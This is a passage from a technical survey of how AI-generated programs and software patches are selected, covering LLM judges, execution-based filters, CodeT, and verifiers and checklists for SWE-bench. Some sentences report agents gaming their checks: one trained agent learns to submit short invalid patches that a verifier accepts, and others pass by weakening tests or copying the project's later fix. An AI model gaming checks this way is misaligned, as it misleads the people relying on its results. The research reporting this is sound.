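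The strongest models are now much better at judging programs. Deng and colleagues collected 900 C++ programs, written by human programmers and five language models, for 39 problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad contests. Two thirds of the programs were wrong, including some that failed only a few tests. The table shows how often each judge was right when it could not run any code.

| Judge | Easier problems | Harder problems |
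|---|---|---|
| Rejecting every program | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 66.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 66.4% | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90.7% | 82.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 82.4% |

The highest accuracy on the harder problems was 90.8%. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.6-35B did no better overall than a rule that rejects everything, although both can solve many contest problems themselves.

A judge that is accurate on single programs can still select poorly when correct programs are rare. Suppose a judge is right 82% of the time about both correct and wrong programs, and one candidate in ten is correct. Out of 1,000 candidates, the judge accepts 82 of the 100 correct programs and 162 of the 900 wrong ones. A program picked at random from those accepted is correct 34% of the time, compared with 10% without the judge.

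Jiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal Generation, Dual Judgment*, tested selection directly by having a model rank four of its own programs. They also trained models to do this, using groups that contained both correct and wrong programs. The reward was the share of correct–wrong pairs that the model ordered correctly. For example, a ranking of correct, wrong, correct, wrong has three of its four such pairs in the right order and earns 0.75.

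| Model, on LiveCodeBench | One program | Best of four, untrained judge | Best of four, trained judge | Trained model writes and judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 65.4% | 68.7% | 70.4% | 72.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62.7% | 65.2% | 68.6% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 45.8% | 55.0% | 58.8% | 59.4% |

The smallest model gained the most from ranking its own programs, even without training. The paper reports no oracle score for these groups of four, so it is unclear how many correct programs the judges missed.

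Learning to rank also made the models better at writing programs, although the reward never depended on the programs they wrote. A single program from the trained Qwen3-30B-Thinking was correct 68.5% of the time, almost as often as the program the original model chose from four. When Jiao and colleagues instead trained the model to imitate correct rankings, its ranking improved but its success rate with a single program stayed at 65.4%.

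## Code rerankers that run the programs

Running a program shows what it does, however natural its text looks. In the task of summing the odd elements in even positions, starting at position 1 instead of 0 barely changes the program's probability, but it changes the output for the list 5, 8, 7, 1 from 12 to 1.

To use this evidence, a reranker needs something to compare the output with. Some tasks include example inputs with their correct outputs. When a task has none, the reranker can compare the candidates' outputs with one another or use tests written by a language model.

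### Filtering by the task's own examples

Programming contests usually show one or two examples and judge each submission on hidden tests. DeepMind's AlphaCode, built to enter such contests, samples up to a million programs per problem but submits at most ten, so it first runs every program on the examples and discards those that fail. According to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), this removes about 99% of the programs, and for roughly one problem in ten, no program passes.

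The same paper reports how much this simple filter can help Codex on APPS, a collection of contest and interview problems, with 1,000 programs per problem.

| APPS problems | One program | One program that passes the examples | Oracle over 1,000 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 4.1% | 22.8% | 25.0% | 89% |
| Interview | 0.1% | 2.6% | 3.7% | 70% |
| Competition | 0.02% | 3.0% | 3.2% | 94% |

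These shares are probably too high, because many wrong programs pass the hidden tests in APPS. The AlphaCode team took 50 problems that one of its models had apparently solved and checked one accepted program for each by hand. They found that 60% of the APPS programs and 30% of the HumanEval programs were wrong. A program that passes the examples and a few similar hidden tests may still fail on unusual inputs.

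### Grouping programs by their outputs

Thousands of programs can pass the filter, and many do the same thing. To avoid wasting submissions on duplicates, AlphaCode uses a second model to write new test inputs from the problem description. AlphaCode runs the remaining programs on these inputs and groups those with identical outputs. It then submits one program from each group, starting with the largest group.

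This step doesn't need correct outputs, and even invalid inputs can help separate programs that behave differently. Starting with the largest group worked best, probably because programs can be wrong in many ways while correct ones tend to behave alike.

Grouping improved modestly on filtering alone. With 100,000 samples per problem, the 41-billion-parameter model solved 27.7% of the test problems when it submitted ten random programs that had passed the filter, and 29.6% when it chose them from groups. For a 1-billion-parameter model, grouping didn't help with 1,000 samples (12.4% without it, 12.2% with it), but it raised the score from 24.2% to 28.4% with a million samples. All these figures allow ten submissions per problem, so they aren't comparable with results for a single choice.

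Shi, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution*, used a similar idea to choose one program. Their method, MBR-Exec, is minimum Bayes risk selection in which the loss between two programs is 0 if they give the same output on every test input and 1 otherwise. It returns the program with the lowest total loss against all the others, which always belongs to the largest group of programs with matching outputs. A program that crashes matches no other program, even one that also crashes. Ties go to the program with the highest log-probability score.

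On Spider, a benchmark of database queries, greedy decoding with a Codex model solved 50.8% of the tasks, and MBR-Exec solved 63.6% by choosing from 25 samples. Much of this gain may come from avoiding queries that fail to run. When Shi and colleagues removed those queries and picked the remaining query with the highest log-probability score, they solved even more tasks than MBR-Exec did. On MBPP, the benchmark of basic Python tasks, comparing outputs on two test inputs worked better than using one, but adding a third made no clear difference.

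### CodeT: scoring programs and tests together

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, had the generator write tests as well as programs. Each test consists of an input and the output that the model expects. Since the model can get that output wrong, a program that fails a test isn't necessarily incorrect. CodeT therefore looks for a group of programs and a group of tests that support each other:

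1. The generator writes many programs and, from a separate prompt, many tests.
2. CodeT runs every program on every test.
3. It groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests.
4. It scores each group and returns a program from the best one.

The basic score is

score of a group = number of programs in it × number of tests they pass

Suppose the generator writes five programs and four tests for the task about odd elements in even positions. Programs A and B are correct, C and D start at position 1, and E adds up every odd number regardless of position. The third test is wrong because it treats position 1 as even.

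| Programs | 1, 2, 3 gives 4 | 5, 8, 7 gives 12 | 2, 7 gives 7 (wrong test) | 9, 4 gives 9 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| C and D | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| E | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | 1 × 4 = 4 |

CodeT returns A or B. Counting only the tests would select E, which passes all four tests because none of the correct ones has an odd number in an odd position. Counting only the programs would leave A and B tied with C and D. MBR-Exec would break this tie by log-probability, which could easily favor the wrong pair, as CodeLlama's ranking showed.

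In their experiments, Chen and colleagues multiplied the number of tests a group passed by the square root of the number of programs in it, because they considered passing more tests to be stronger evidence than having more matching programs. The square root can change which group ranks first, as it does in a HumanEval task where the function must remove the vowels from a text. Thirty-one correct programs passed 170 tests, while 41 programs that did not handle capital letters passed 147. With the plain product, the incorrect group scores higher, 6,027 to 5,270. With the square root, the correct group scores higher, 947 to 941.

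### What CodeT gained

The table shows CodeT's results with 100 programs per task on HumanEval and MBPP, 50 on APPS, and 1,000 on CodeContests, the AlphaCode team's collection of contest problems. The shares of the gap are approximate because the baseline is one program from greedy decoding, not a random choice from the pool.

| Generator and benchmark | Greedy decoding | CodeT | Oracle | Share of the gap closed |
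|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex002, HumanEval | 47.0% | 65.8% | 92.1% | 42% |
| Codex002, MBPP | 58.1% | 67.7% | 84.5% | 36% |
| Codex002, APPS introductory | 27.2% | 34.6% | 59.4% | 23% |
| Codex002, APPS competition | 1.8% | 2.2% | 12.1% | 4% |
| Codex002, CodeContests | 0.7% | 2.1% | 13.9% | 11% |
| CodeGen 16B, HumanEval | 29.7% | 36.7% | 73.7% | 16% |

Both parts of the score contributed. With Codex002 on HumanEval, ranking by the number of matching programs alone solved 55.9% of the tasks, ranking by passed tests alone solved 58.4%, and combining the two solved 65.8%. With a weaker Codex model, ranking by passed tests alone did worse than greedy decoding (29.9% against 33.5%).

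Test quality mattered a great deal. When Chen and colleagues replaced CodeGen's tests with tests from Codex002, CodeT's score on CodeGen's programs rose from 36.7% to 47.7%, which closes 41% of the gap. The number of tests mattered less. Ten tests per task raised Codex002 from 47.0% to 56.5%, about half the gain from several hundred.

In these experiments, the team removed the examples from each task so that the model could not copy them into its tests. In a separate experiment, they restored one example per problem and used it to filter the programs. On CodeContests, this raised accuracy from 1.0% to 9.9%, compared with 3.2% for CodeT without the filter and 15.2% for an oracle. Adding CodeT after the filter lowered accuracy slightly, to 9.6%, which the team blamed on poor generated tests. On introductory APPS problems, CodeT helped after filtering, raising accuracy from 43.6% to 49.6%. A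 single reliable example can therefore help more than hundreds of generated tests when the problems are too hard for the model writing the tests.

### Comparing the methods on the same programs

These studies used different generators and numbers of candidates, so their gains are hard to compare. *DOCE* (Li, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) applied several methods to pools of 50 programs from CodeLlama-7B. CodeScore, in the table below, is a neural network trained to predict from a program's text whether it will pass its tests. The percentages in parentheses show how much of the gap between random choice and the oracle each method closed.

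| Selection method | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 30.2 | 41.9 | 13.3 |
| Mean log-probability | 38.7 (18%) | 42.6 (2%) | 16.3 (10%) |
| Coder-Reviewer | 40.5 (22%) | 43.1 (4%) | 15.9 (8%) |
| CodeScore | 30.2 (0%) | – | 14.1 (3%) |
| MBR-Exec | 49.5 (42%) | 57.8 (53%) | 23.7 (34%) |
| Filtering by examples | 59.7 (64%) | 60.8 (63%) | 29.6 (53%) |
| Filtering, then MBR-Exec | 70.1 (87%) | 69.3 (91%) | 38.7 (82%) |
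| Oracle | 76.2 | 72.0 | 44.1 |

Every method that ran the programs did better than every method that didn't. The likelihood-based methods barely improved on greedy decoding, which solved 39.0%, 44.8% and 13.4%. Adding log-probability after filtering and grouping the programs made almost no difference on the two basic benchmarks and lowered the LiveCodeBench score from 38.7% to 33.4%.

The comparison favors MBR-Exec, which received the inputs of the hidden tests, though not the outputs. Two programs that agree on all those inputs are certain to get the same grade, and a user would rarely have such well-chosen inputs. But MBR-Exec with filtering needed only about 20 inputs per task on HumanEval+ and five on MBPP+ to reach its best results.

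Execution also changes which sampling temperature works best. Shi and colleagues recommended staying below 0.5, but Li and colleagues, who used filtering and grouping, got their best results at temperatures of 1.6 to 1.8 on the basic tasks and 1.2 to 1.4 on LiveCodeBench. Higher temperatures produce more bad programs, but filtering by execution removes most of them and leaves a more varied set of good ones.

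### When programs and tests share a mistake

CodeT assumes that wrong programs rarely agree with one another by chance. But if the generator misreads the task, the same misreading can appear in many programs and in the tests. If all four tests in the five-program example counted positions from 1, C and D would pass every test and score 8, while A and B would score zero.

In a real case from HumanEval, the function had to find the smallest sum of any consecutive numbers in a list. Sixteen wrong programs passed 102 tests, and seven correct ones passed 96. The wrong programs start a new total whenever the current one is negative, which is the rule for finding the *largest* sum. For the list −1, −2, they return −2 instead of −3. The wrong group had both more programs and more passed tests, so weighting the two differently would not have ranked a correct program first.

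With the weakest of the three Codex models, CodeT chose a wrong program on 53 of the 164 HumanEval tasks even though a correct one was available. Chen and colleagues attributed 20% of these failures to ambiguous task descriptions, edge cases that the tests did not cover, and missing import statements, and the rest to the model misunderstanding the task.

One of the ambiguous tasks was to return the "sum( first index value, last index value)" of a list. Three programs correctly added the first and last numbers and passed 158 tests. Four others added every number from first to last and passed only 138 tests, but the reranker scored them higher, 276 to 274.

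In another task, the function had to check whether a text's length is a prime number. Twenty programs wrongly accepted a length of 1 and passed 205 tests, while nine correct programs passed 222. The reranker still ranked the wrong group higher because it contained more programs. Many programs can easily share an error on one unusual input, and only tests that include that input can reveal it.

A large group can also form because its programs are trivial. On CodeContests, an average of 92 of Codex002's 1,000 programs per problem just returned the input or a constant. Programs that always print zero produce identical outputs, so grouping by outputs can rank them first. Chen and colleagues gave this as the reason their version of AlphaCode's grouping reached only 55.1% on HumanEval with Codex002, compared with CodeT's 65.8%. Trivial programs fail most generated tests, which lowers their CodeT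 score.

Some code is too risky or impractical to run. Shi and colleagues did not execute commands for Bash, a language for controlling a computer, because they were difficult to run in an isolated environment. They compared the commands' wording instead, which they recommend when execution is impossible. Writing tests also takes more computation as tasks get longer. For its comparison with CodeT, *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) sampled the test writer 100 times per problem on HumanEval+ but only 20 times on LiveCodeBench. Code from a larger project may also need the project's whole test suite and software environment.

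### Better tests and better agreement

One way to get better tests is to vary existing ones. For CodeContests, the AlphaCode team made small random changes to known inputs and kept a new input only if 30 correct solutions gave the same output. They also removed problems that had too few tests. Among the accepted programs they checked, the two steps together cut the share that were wrong from 62% to 4%. Varying tests this way works for building benchmarks, but someone who needs a new program has no correct solutions to compare.

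*DuET* (2026) predicts the expected output for a test input by a weighted vote. Some votes come from running generated programs, and others come from a language model that works through pseudocode, an informal description of the program's steps. A coding mistake in the programs doesn't necessarily affect the pseudocode, so each source can correct errors in the other.

*Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) applies CodeT's agreement rule to the tests instead of the programs. It generates tests that several samples agree on, along with candidate programs that the model has checked by answering verification questions. It then discards tests that lack support from the programs. *TDD-Agent* (2026) lets the model revise either the program or the tests after a failure, whereas earlier methods treated the tests as fixed. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* groups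 programs using symbolic analysis, which covers whole ranges of inputs and so relies less on a few well-chosen examples.

These methods can remove accidental errors, such as a miscalculated output. They help less when the model consistently misunderstands the task, because the votes, programs and revised tests may all reflect the same misunderstanding. An example from the user provides information about the task that the model's own outputs cannot, even when they agree.

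### Quick tests before a learned ranker

Even with good tests, running a full suite on every candidate can be slow. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* tested a compromise in which a few tests remove obvious failures and a reward model ranks the rest. The table shows how often the top choice among 64 programs was correct when a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the programs and a 1.5-billion-parameter ranker ordered them.

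| Method | CodeContests | Programs per second on CodeContests | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranker alone | 6.3% | 23 | 81.4% | 69.7% |
| Ten tests, then ranker | 18.1% | 66 | 90.1% | 86.6% |
| Ten tests, then voting | 17.1% | 121 | 92.5% | 86.1% |
| Full test suite | 20.7% | 3 | 96.0% | 90.0% |

The full test suite is an oracle here, because the same tests define which programs are correct. The paper reports that running ten tests and then a ranker was 11.64 times as fast as running the full suite and 8.26% less accurate. The accuracy loss is relative and averaged over the three benchmarks and two ranker sizes. On CodeContests, accuracy fell from 20.7% to 18.1%, a relative loss of 13%.

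The tests help partly because they catch mistakes that the ranker misses. Programs with syntax errors already had an average rank of 97 out of 128, so removing them changed little. Programs that failed the first test had an average rank of 65, near the middle. Many of their bugs barely alter the text, such as using Python's `/` where the program needs `//`, which rounds down to a whole number. The tests also leave the ranker with far fewer programs to read. On CodeContests, ten tests removed 90% to 97% of the candidates.

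The ranker added little after the ten tests. Choosing the most common program, after standardizing the formatting, was slightly worse than the ranker on CodeContests and MBPP, better on HumanEval, and faster on all three. The study's results are therefore stronger evidence for running a few quick tests than for using the learned ranker. All the tests came from the benchmarks, so the speed figures don't include the time needed to write them.

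### Combining tests with a judge for circuit designs

Generated tests are less reliable in languages with little training data, such as Verilog, which engineers use to describe digital circuits. *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine generators on two benchmarks, with ten candidates per problem. On VerilogEval-v2, CodeT closed only 4% of the gap between greedy decoding and the oracle when each generator wrote its own tests, and 30% when GPT-5 wrote them. For the six models that provided probabilities, reranking by mean log-probability solved 35.5% of VerilogEval-v2 problems, compared with 41.8% for greedy decoding.

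The team's own method, EAHC, combines generated tests with a judge that reads the code. A 4-billion-parameter model writes the tests with the help of similar examples from a database. EAHC then groups candidates that have the same test results. The same small model, trained on verified judgments, also decides three times whether each candidate is correct, without seeing the test results. A group's score is

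0.6 × share of tests passed + 0.4 × highest share of "yes" verdicts for any candidate in the group

For example, a group that passes four of five tests and whose top candidate has three "yes" verdicts scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.88. A group that passes all five tests but whose top candidate has only one "yes" verdict scores 0.73. EAHC picks the group with the highest score and returns its candidate with the most "yes" verdicts.

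| Method, average over nine generators | VerilogEval-v2 | Share of the gap closed | ResBench | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 54.0% | – | 53.2% | – |
| CodeT, generator's own tests | 54.7% | 4% | 58.7% | 23% |
| CodeT, GPT-5's tests | 59.2% | 30% | 63.3% | 41% |
| EAHC's judge alone | 62.8% | 51% | 63.1% | 40% |
| EAHC | 65.1% | 64% | 68.3% | 61% |
| Oracle | 71.3% | – | 77.8% | – |

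On VerilogEval-v2 and ResBench, 12.8% and 6.6% of the wrong programs passed the generated tests, but 47.3% and 49.6% of the correct programs failed them. A strict filter would therefore discard about half the correct programs, which is why EAHC uses the tests only as part of a score. When two programs for the same problem both passed all the hidden tests, the judge should have scored them equally, but it gave them different scores in 15.3% of pairs on VerilogEval-v2 and 27.4% on ResBench, sometimes even when their text was identical.

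Showing the judge the test results lowered selection accuracy from 65.1% to 60.6% on VerilogEval-v2 and from 68.3% to 63.7% on ResBench. The judge tended to approve whatever passed and reject whatever failed, so it no longer corrected the tests' mistakes. But the experiment changed only the judge's prompt, and a judge trained to question test results might do better.

The gains were also smaller for strong generators. GPT-5 solved 85.9% of VerilogEval-v2 with greedy decoding but 84.0% when EAHC chose from ten samples, although the oracle reached 92.3%.

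The tests and the judge were wrong on the same problems more often than chance would predict, even though they used separate evidence. Among VerilogEval-v2 problems with both correct and wrong candidates, the tests and the judge both chose a wrong program 16.1% of the time, compared with the 9.4% expected if their errors were unrelated. Some of these problems are probably hard for both. In others, the description leaves out a detail, such as whether a high or low signal resets the circuit, and the tests and the judge can both get it wrong.

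## Patches for real software repositories

Most programmers work on existing software, where a change in one file can break another. SWE-bench Verified tests this kind of work with 500 real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives each issue's description and the project's code from before the fix, and must produce a patch, a list of lines to add and remove.

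The benchmark then runs two groups of hidden tests. Fail-to-pass tests check the reported problem, so they fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. Pass-to-pass tests check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. A patch resolves the issue only if it passes every test in both groups. In *SWE-World*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) gathered 16,550 similar issues for training. On average, a fix changed about 19 lines, and an issue had 2 fail-to-pass and 42 pass-to-pass tests.

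The generator here is an agent that runs a command or edits a file, uses the result to choose its next step, and continues until it submits a patch. Each candidate is therefore a whole attempt, and a selector can read either the full record of steps or only the final patch.

### Why token probability is a poor guide to a long attempt

In the experiment by Sunkaraneni and colleagues, GPT-5.4 nano wrote about 50,000 tokens per attempt, most of them outside the patch. In the earlier example of a 60-token program, one wrong index changed the mean log-probability by 0.004. Over 50,000 tokens, the same mistake would change it by less than 0.00001, and the wording of a single search command could easily change it more.

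The summed score also penalizes attempts that check their work, because running tests takes extra steps. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter agent, trained at NVIDIA, that resolved 62.2% of the issues when it could run code and 57.7% when it could not. In the training data, attempts without code execution were about 40% shorter, so the summed score would tend to favor the less successful approach.

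Each token's probability also depends on the steps before it. If an agent attributes a bug to the wrong function early on, its later edits to that function may all be highly probable. None of the comparisons below ranks attempts by the generator's own log-probability, so they don't show how badly that ranking would do.

### Verifiers that answer yes or no

A common alternative is to train a second model to read an attempt and predict whether it resolved the issue. The score comes from the probabilities of two possible answers:

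score = p(yes) / [p(yes) + p(no)]

If the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 and "no" a probability of 0.20, the score is 0.75. The SWE-Gym project released a verifier of this kind for OpenHands, a program for running software agents. The later projects R2E-Gym and SWE-Lego released others.

Ludwig and colleagues tested four of these verifiers on 32 attempts per issue from each of their three agents. All figures are percentages of issues resolved.

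| Agent size | Mean of 32 attempts | OpenHands verifier | R2E-Gym verifier | SWE-Lego, 8B | SWE-Lego, 30B | Oracle | Gap closed by the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 50.0 | 52.9 | 55.9 | 57.9 | 57.9 | 76.0 | 30% |
| 14B | 57.4 | 62.0 | 62.6 | 60.6 | 61.0 | 78.4 | 25% |
| 32B | 60.1 | 63.8 | 63.8 | 64.6 | 64.0 | 79.8 | 23% |

Even the best verifier closed at most a third of the gap. No verifier was best for all three agents, and a developer would have to choose one without knowing these results. The larger SWE-Lego verifier was no more reliable than the smaller one. With the best verifier, 32 attempts by the 7B agent resolved about as many issues as a single attempt by the 14B agent.

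The gap in success rate between the selected patches and an oracle's choices kept growing as the number of attempts rose. More attempts produced more correct patches, but the verifiers often failed to select them.

### Predicting the test report

Sun and colleagues argue that a single yes-or-no answer skips the reasoning needed to judge a patch. Their verifier works through what the tests would do, writes a test report, and then gives a verdict of 1 or 0. They trained it on 21,000 examples from real test runs, half of them successful. A larger model with access to the true results wrote the reasoning for these examples.

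They query the verifier three times about each of eight attempts and return the attempt with the highest average verdict. This average can take only four values, so ties are likely. They also report a temperature of 0, at which repeated queries should give nearly identical answers.

Selecting from eight attempts resolved 68.2% of issues, compared with 55.0% for a single attempt. On the same attempts, the R2E-Gym verifier reached 59.4% and the OpenHands verifier 59.6%. The R2E-Gym verifier stopped improving after about five attempts. The oracle appears only as a curve in a chart, so we can't calculate exactly how much of the gap to the oracle selection closed.

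This comparison strongly favors the new verifier. According to the published prompt, the verifier receives the project's own correct patch and the hidden tests, then judges whether the agent's patch is equivalent to the correct one. That is reasonable for the system's main purpose, which was generating training data for issues that someone had already fixed. A user with an unresolved issue has neither the correct patch nor the hidden tests, so the 13.2-point gain doesn't show what the method would achieve in practice.

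Even with this information, the 32-billion-parameter verifier correctly predicted the test outcome for only 75.4% of attempts. Writing out the reasoning seemed to help. In a comparison using 4,000 training examples, accuracy was 71.2% with written reasoning and 57.8% without it. When Sun and colleagues used a verifier without reasoning as the reward for training an agent, the agent learned to submit short, invalid patches that the verifier marked as correct.

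### A checklist written for each issue

In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored each repository for up to 30 turns and wrote a checklist for judging patches. The model could read the code and the existing tests, but not the hidden tests, the correct patch or the project's later history.

The checklist has four parts. One asks whether the patch changes the right files and no more than necessary, and another whether it does what the issue requests. The third looks for cheating, such as weakening a test, and the fourth for problems the code would have when run. Each item has a weight from 1 to 3. GPT-5 then reads the issue, the checklist and a patch, and marks each item as met (1) or not met (0). The score is

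(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where w is an item's weight and s is its mark. Suppose a checklist has four items with weights of 3, 3, 2 and 1. A patch that meets all but the third scores 7/9, or 0.78.

Raghavendra and colleagues compared this method with four others on the same 16 patches per issue. The percentages in parentheses show the share of the gap closed.

| Selection method | Patches from Qwen3-32B | Patches from Qwen3-Coder-30B |
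|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6 | 39.6 |
| Patch most similar to the others | 33.2 (37%) | 47.6 (31%) |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6 (38%) | 49.0 (36%) |
| Similarity to an agent's own patch | 35.0 (43%) | 49.6 (38%) |
| GPT-5 scores the patch directly | 37.1 (50%) | 50.2 (41%) |
| Checklist | 40.6 (63%) | 54.2 (56%) |
| Oracle | 51.4 | 65.6 |

Running generated tests was less effective than reading the patch, the reverse of what happened with short programs. In a large repository, the agent has to write tests that work with the project's setup and distinguish good patches from bad ones. If the agent failed to produce a usable test file, every patch for that issue scored zero. Raghavendra and colleagues also suggest that comparing patches with a reference can penalize a correct fix written differently.

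Much of the improvement comes from using strong models as verifiers. GPT-5 closed half of the gap on the Qwen3-32B patches without a checklist or access to the repository. Someone with access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 could also ask it to write the patches, and would probably resolve more than 40.6% of the issues. The experiment is therefore more useful as a comparison of selection methods than as a practical way to use Qwen3-32B. The setup would make more sense if a cheaper model wrote the checklists, which the team reports smaller models can learn to do.

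### A general language model as judge

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge without any further training. It reads the records of two attempts and rates each on a scale with 20 levels. An ordinary judge would return the most probable rating. Kwok and colleagues instead calculate the expected rating from the probabilities of all the levels:

expected rating = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + … + p(20) × 20

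For example, suppose the judge gives attempt A a 60% chance of a rating of 18 and a 40% chance of a 12. Attempt B has a 90% chance of an 18 and a 10% chance of a 12. The two attempts tie on most probable rating, which is 18 for both, but B wins on expected rating, 17.4 to 15.6.

The judge rates each pair eight times on each of three criteria: whether an attempt meets the requirements, whether its output has the right form, and whether its record shows signs of failure. The system averages these ratings, converts the differences between attempts into preference probabilities, and returns the attempt with the highest average preference.

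In one task from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, two agents had to speed up a database query without changing its output. The successful agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the results directly. The other agent stopped the original query early, added indexes to a copy of the database, and ran the original query there. Its new query passed its own check but failed the hidden test. The record of its steps showed the mistake in how it checked.

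In 100 evaluations of these two attempts, a judge using an ordinary five-point scale rated the correct one higher 12 times and tied them 88 times. Breaking the ties at random would give about 56 correct choices. Choosing by the expected rating on the 20-level scale gave 77 correct choices and 23 wrong ones.

On SWE-bench Verified, the system chose among one attempt each by Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The three models resolved 76.1% of the issues on average, while the selected patches resolved 78.2%. An oracle would have resolved 84.4%, so the judge closed 25% of the gap between the average and the oracle. Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest of the three, resolved 76.8% alone, so judging added only 1.4 points to its result, or seven issues out of 500. The method did better on Terminal-Bench, where choosing among five attempts by GPT-5.5 raised the success rate from 83.1% to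 86.5%. An oracle would have reached 92.1%, so the method closed 38% of the gap.

It is unclear whether a judge should read the whole attempt. The full record can expose a flawed check, as in the database example, but an agent's explanations can also persuade a judge that a wrong patch is right. For this reason, Raghavendra and colleagues showed their judges only the final patches.

Using different generators may also raise coverage more than repeating one. Three attempts by three models had an oracle score of 84.4%, compared with 79.8% for 32 attempts by NVIDIA's best agent. The models differ in strength, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But Sunkaraneni and colleagues show that variety can matter because more attempts cannot help a generator that has no chance of solving an issue, while a different generator might solve it.

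### Which parts of a selector matter

Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested different selectors on the same patches, so differences in the candidates could not affect the results. In their main method, GPT-5.4 nano compares patches two at a time. It proposes a cause for the bug, lists what each patch changes, checks for side effects, and then chooses a patch or declares a tie. A patch wins a comparison only if the model chooses it in both orders of presentation, which guards against a bias toward the first or second position. The system returns the patch with the most wins.

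The full version first collects five separate yes-or-no judgments on each patch and removes any patch with no "yes" votes. It resolved 76.4% of the issues, against 79.0% for the oracle. Choosing at random among the same eight patches resolved 68.4%. Measured from that baseline instead of a separate run, the full version closed 75% of the gap to the oracle.

Most of the gain came from comparing every pair of patches. Without the yes-or-no filter, the method resolved 75.8% of issues, only three issues fewer. Replacing the full set of comparisons with a knockout tournament lowered the rate to 74.6%, because a correct patch can drop out after one bad comparison. A stricter filter that required all five votes to be "yes" resolved 76.0%, since it also removed some correct patches.

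The same kind of pairwise comparison worked less well on patches from other generators. The pairwise results in the table below use three votes per pair and no filter.

| Generator | Random choice | Shortest patch | Patch most similar to the others | Pairwise comparison | Oracle | Gap closed by pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.4 | 69.4 | 70.0 | 75.7 | 79.0 | 69% |
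| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.4 | 65.4 | 67.4 | 72.3 | 79.2 | 46% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 53.8 | 29.4 | 57.4 | 67.1 | 76.6 | 58% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 56.0 | 62.8 | 62.6 | 61.0 | 74.8 | 27% |

For Gemma, choosing the shortest patch worked better than asking a judge to choose. Even returning Gemma's first attempt resolved 61.8% of the issues, slightly more than the judge's choices. But choosing the shortest patch worked very badly for Qwen3.6-35B, possibly because some of its failed attempts ended with almost no changes. A developer would therefore need to test a selection method on each new generator.

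Access to the repository also improved the judge. Without it, Qwen3.6-27B picked the correct patch over a wrong one 54% of the time, counting ties as half. With it, that figure rose to 59%, and the share of issues resolved rose from 67.0% to 69.6%. The paper reports this as an increase from 24% to 40% of the gap closed, which implies a baseline of about 63%. Measured from the 66.4% listed for random choice, the shares would be 5% and 25%.

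Yes-or-no judgments by the same model were almost useless. It accepted 94% of the correct patches and 96% of the wrong ones. Comparing two patches can reveal a difference that is hard to notice when each patch looks plausible by itself.

With the GPT-5.4 nano patches, 15 votes per pair worked no better than three. If the judge's errors were independent, a judge that is right 59% of the time on a single vote would be right 76% of the time when the majority of 15 votes decides. The lack of improvement suggests that the judge tends to repeat the same mistakes, and that new information would help more than further votes.

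### What it costs to judge long attempts

The table shows the estimated cost per issue for the eight GPT-5.4 nano attempts and the judging together.

| Judging method | Total cost per issue | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | $0.90 | 68.4% |
| One vote per pair | $0.97 | 75.5% |
| Three votes per pair | $1.10 | 76.2% |
| Three votes per pair and five yes-or-no votes per patch | $1.25 | 76.4% |
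| Fifteen votes per pair | $1.85 | 75.9% |

A single vote per pair cost seven cents and brought most of the improvement. Judging used few tokens because the judge read only the issue and the patches, cut off at 2,000 and 8,000 characters respectively, while the agent reread its growing record at every step. Generating eight attempts used about 15.5 million tokens per issue. Judging in the version with five yes-or-no votes added 0.45 million, or 2.8% of the total.

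Judging accounted for about 28% of the estimated cost, more than its share of total tokens. It produced 40% of all output tokens, while most of the agent's tokens were input, which usually costs much less than output.

Comparing whole attempts would require far more input tokens than the 46,000 that Sunkaraneni and colleagues used. Eight attempts form 28 pairs, so one vote per pair would require 2.8 million tokens if the judge read 50,000 from each attempt. Kwok and colleagues limit this total for larger pools by comparing every attempt with only a few of the strongest ones. With a checklist, one agent inspects the repository once and the judge then grades each patch separately, so 16 patches need 16 gradings instead of 120 pairwise comparisons.

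The alternative is to pay for a better generator. Sunkaraneni and colleagues cite a score of 76.4% for one attempt by Claude Opus 4.5, at $1.05 per issue. That score is close to what GPT-5.4 nano achieved with eight attempts and selection. The costs come from different setups, but they don't show a clear saving from using the smaller model.

### Is passing the hidden tests what the user wants?

A patch can pass every hidden test and still be a poor fix. It might handle the one input the tests check but leave the underlying bug in place, or it might rewrite code unrelated to the issue. A good patch can also fail if the tests require a detail missing from the issue, such as the exact wording of an error message.

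If the repository still contains its later history, an agent can also pass by looking up the project's own fix, which would not exist yet for a new issue. Ludwig and colleagues removed the later history, and Sun and colleagues blocked commands that would reveal it.

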